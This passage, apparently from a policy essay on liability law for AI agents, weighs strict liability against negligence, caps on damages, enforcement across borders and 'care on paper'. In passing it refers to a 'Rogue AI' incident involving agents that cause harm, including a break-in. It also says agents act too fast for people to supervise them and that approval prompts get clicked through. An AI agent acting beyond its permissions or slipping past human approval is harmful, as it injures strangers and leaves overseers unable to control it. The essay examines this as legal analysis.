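The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that two earlier Hawley bills, including the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy. Some members of the Singapore group worried more narrowly that, because an agent can cause many kinds of harm to many people, a company facing unlimited strict liability might not offer one.

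A product can be worth keeping on the market even if its profits cannot cover the harm it causes, because the company often does not receive most of the benefit. The usual reply, that such a product should be withdrawn, is right when the company does. Suppose an agent is worth €10 million a year to its users and causes €4 million of expected harm, while competition keeps its maker's profit before damages to €3 million. Society gains €6 million from the agent, but a maker that had to pay for all the harm would withdraw it. The maker could raise its prices only if none of its competitors could avoid the same liability.

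The Singapore group suggested limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. With a one-step limit, Z could recover its losses but the strangers probably could not. Each limit makes it easier to offer an agent by leaving some victims to bear their own losses, so convenience for the industry is not enough to justify it.

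Another objection is that strict liability discourages care. The Business Times article, by the chief technology officer of Singapore's government technology agency, argues that a company has no incentive to test its agent properly if it has to pay either way. But a well-tested agent causes fewer accidents. If testing costs €100,000 and cuts the chance of a €10 million loss from 5% to 2%, it saves the company €300,000 in expected damages. The objection is stronger for users, because Alice has less reason to write careful instructions if Y always pays, although a court could reduce the compensation of careless users.

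### Defendants in several countries

Y might be in California, Z's servers in Ireland and the strangers in a dozen other countries. AB 316 would not help a stranger who sued under another country's law, and a judgment is worth little if the courts where the defendant keeps its money cannot enforce it.

The EU directive deals with part of this by letting an injured person sue certain parties within the EU, such as the importer or the authorised representative of a foreign manufacturer. However, software that users download directly from abroad may have no importer. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign AI providers to register a person or firm in the United States that can receive legal papers for them. That would make it easier to start a lawsuit but would not guarantee that the provider had any money in the country.

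### Care on paper

Negligence law encourages companies to take care, but also to produce evidence of care, which may be cheaper. A company can write a safety policy, warn users that agents behave unpredictably and require a person to approve every risky action, without making a break-in much less likely. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports a warning from METR's president, Chris Painter, that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. A court that accepted an approval prompt as reasonable care would reward a safeguard that most testers in Anthropic's study clicked through.

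Strict liability reduces this problem because paperwork does not lower the damages a company owes. Under negligence, much depends on which evidence courts ask for. Courts can learn from logs how often a company's approval step stopped a harmful action and what happened after earlier warnings, while a policy document shows only what the company intended. OpenAI had an incident process in June 2026, but its staff still let the test run continue after an alert, which a court would have missed if it had looked only at whether the process existed.

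Asking for such evidence may also lead a company's lawyers to advise it to record less, because a record of every near miss gives future opponents proof that the company knew of a danger. The Singapore group suggested requiring companies to keep records. Courts could enforce this by presuming fault when required records are missing, much as verifiable agent insurance lets a user win a claim if the provider fails to deliver its log.
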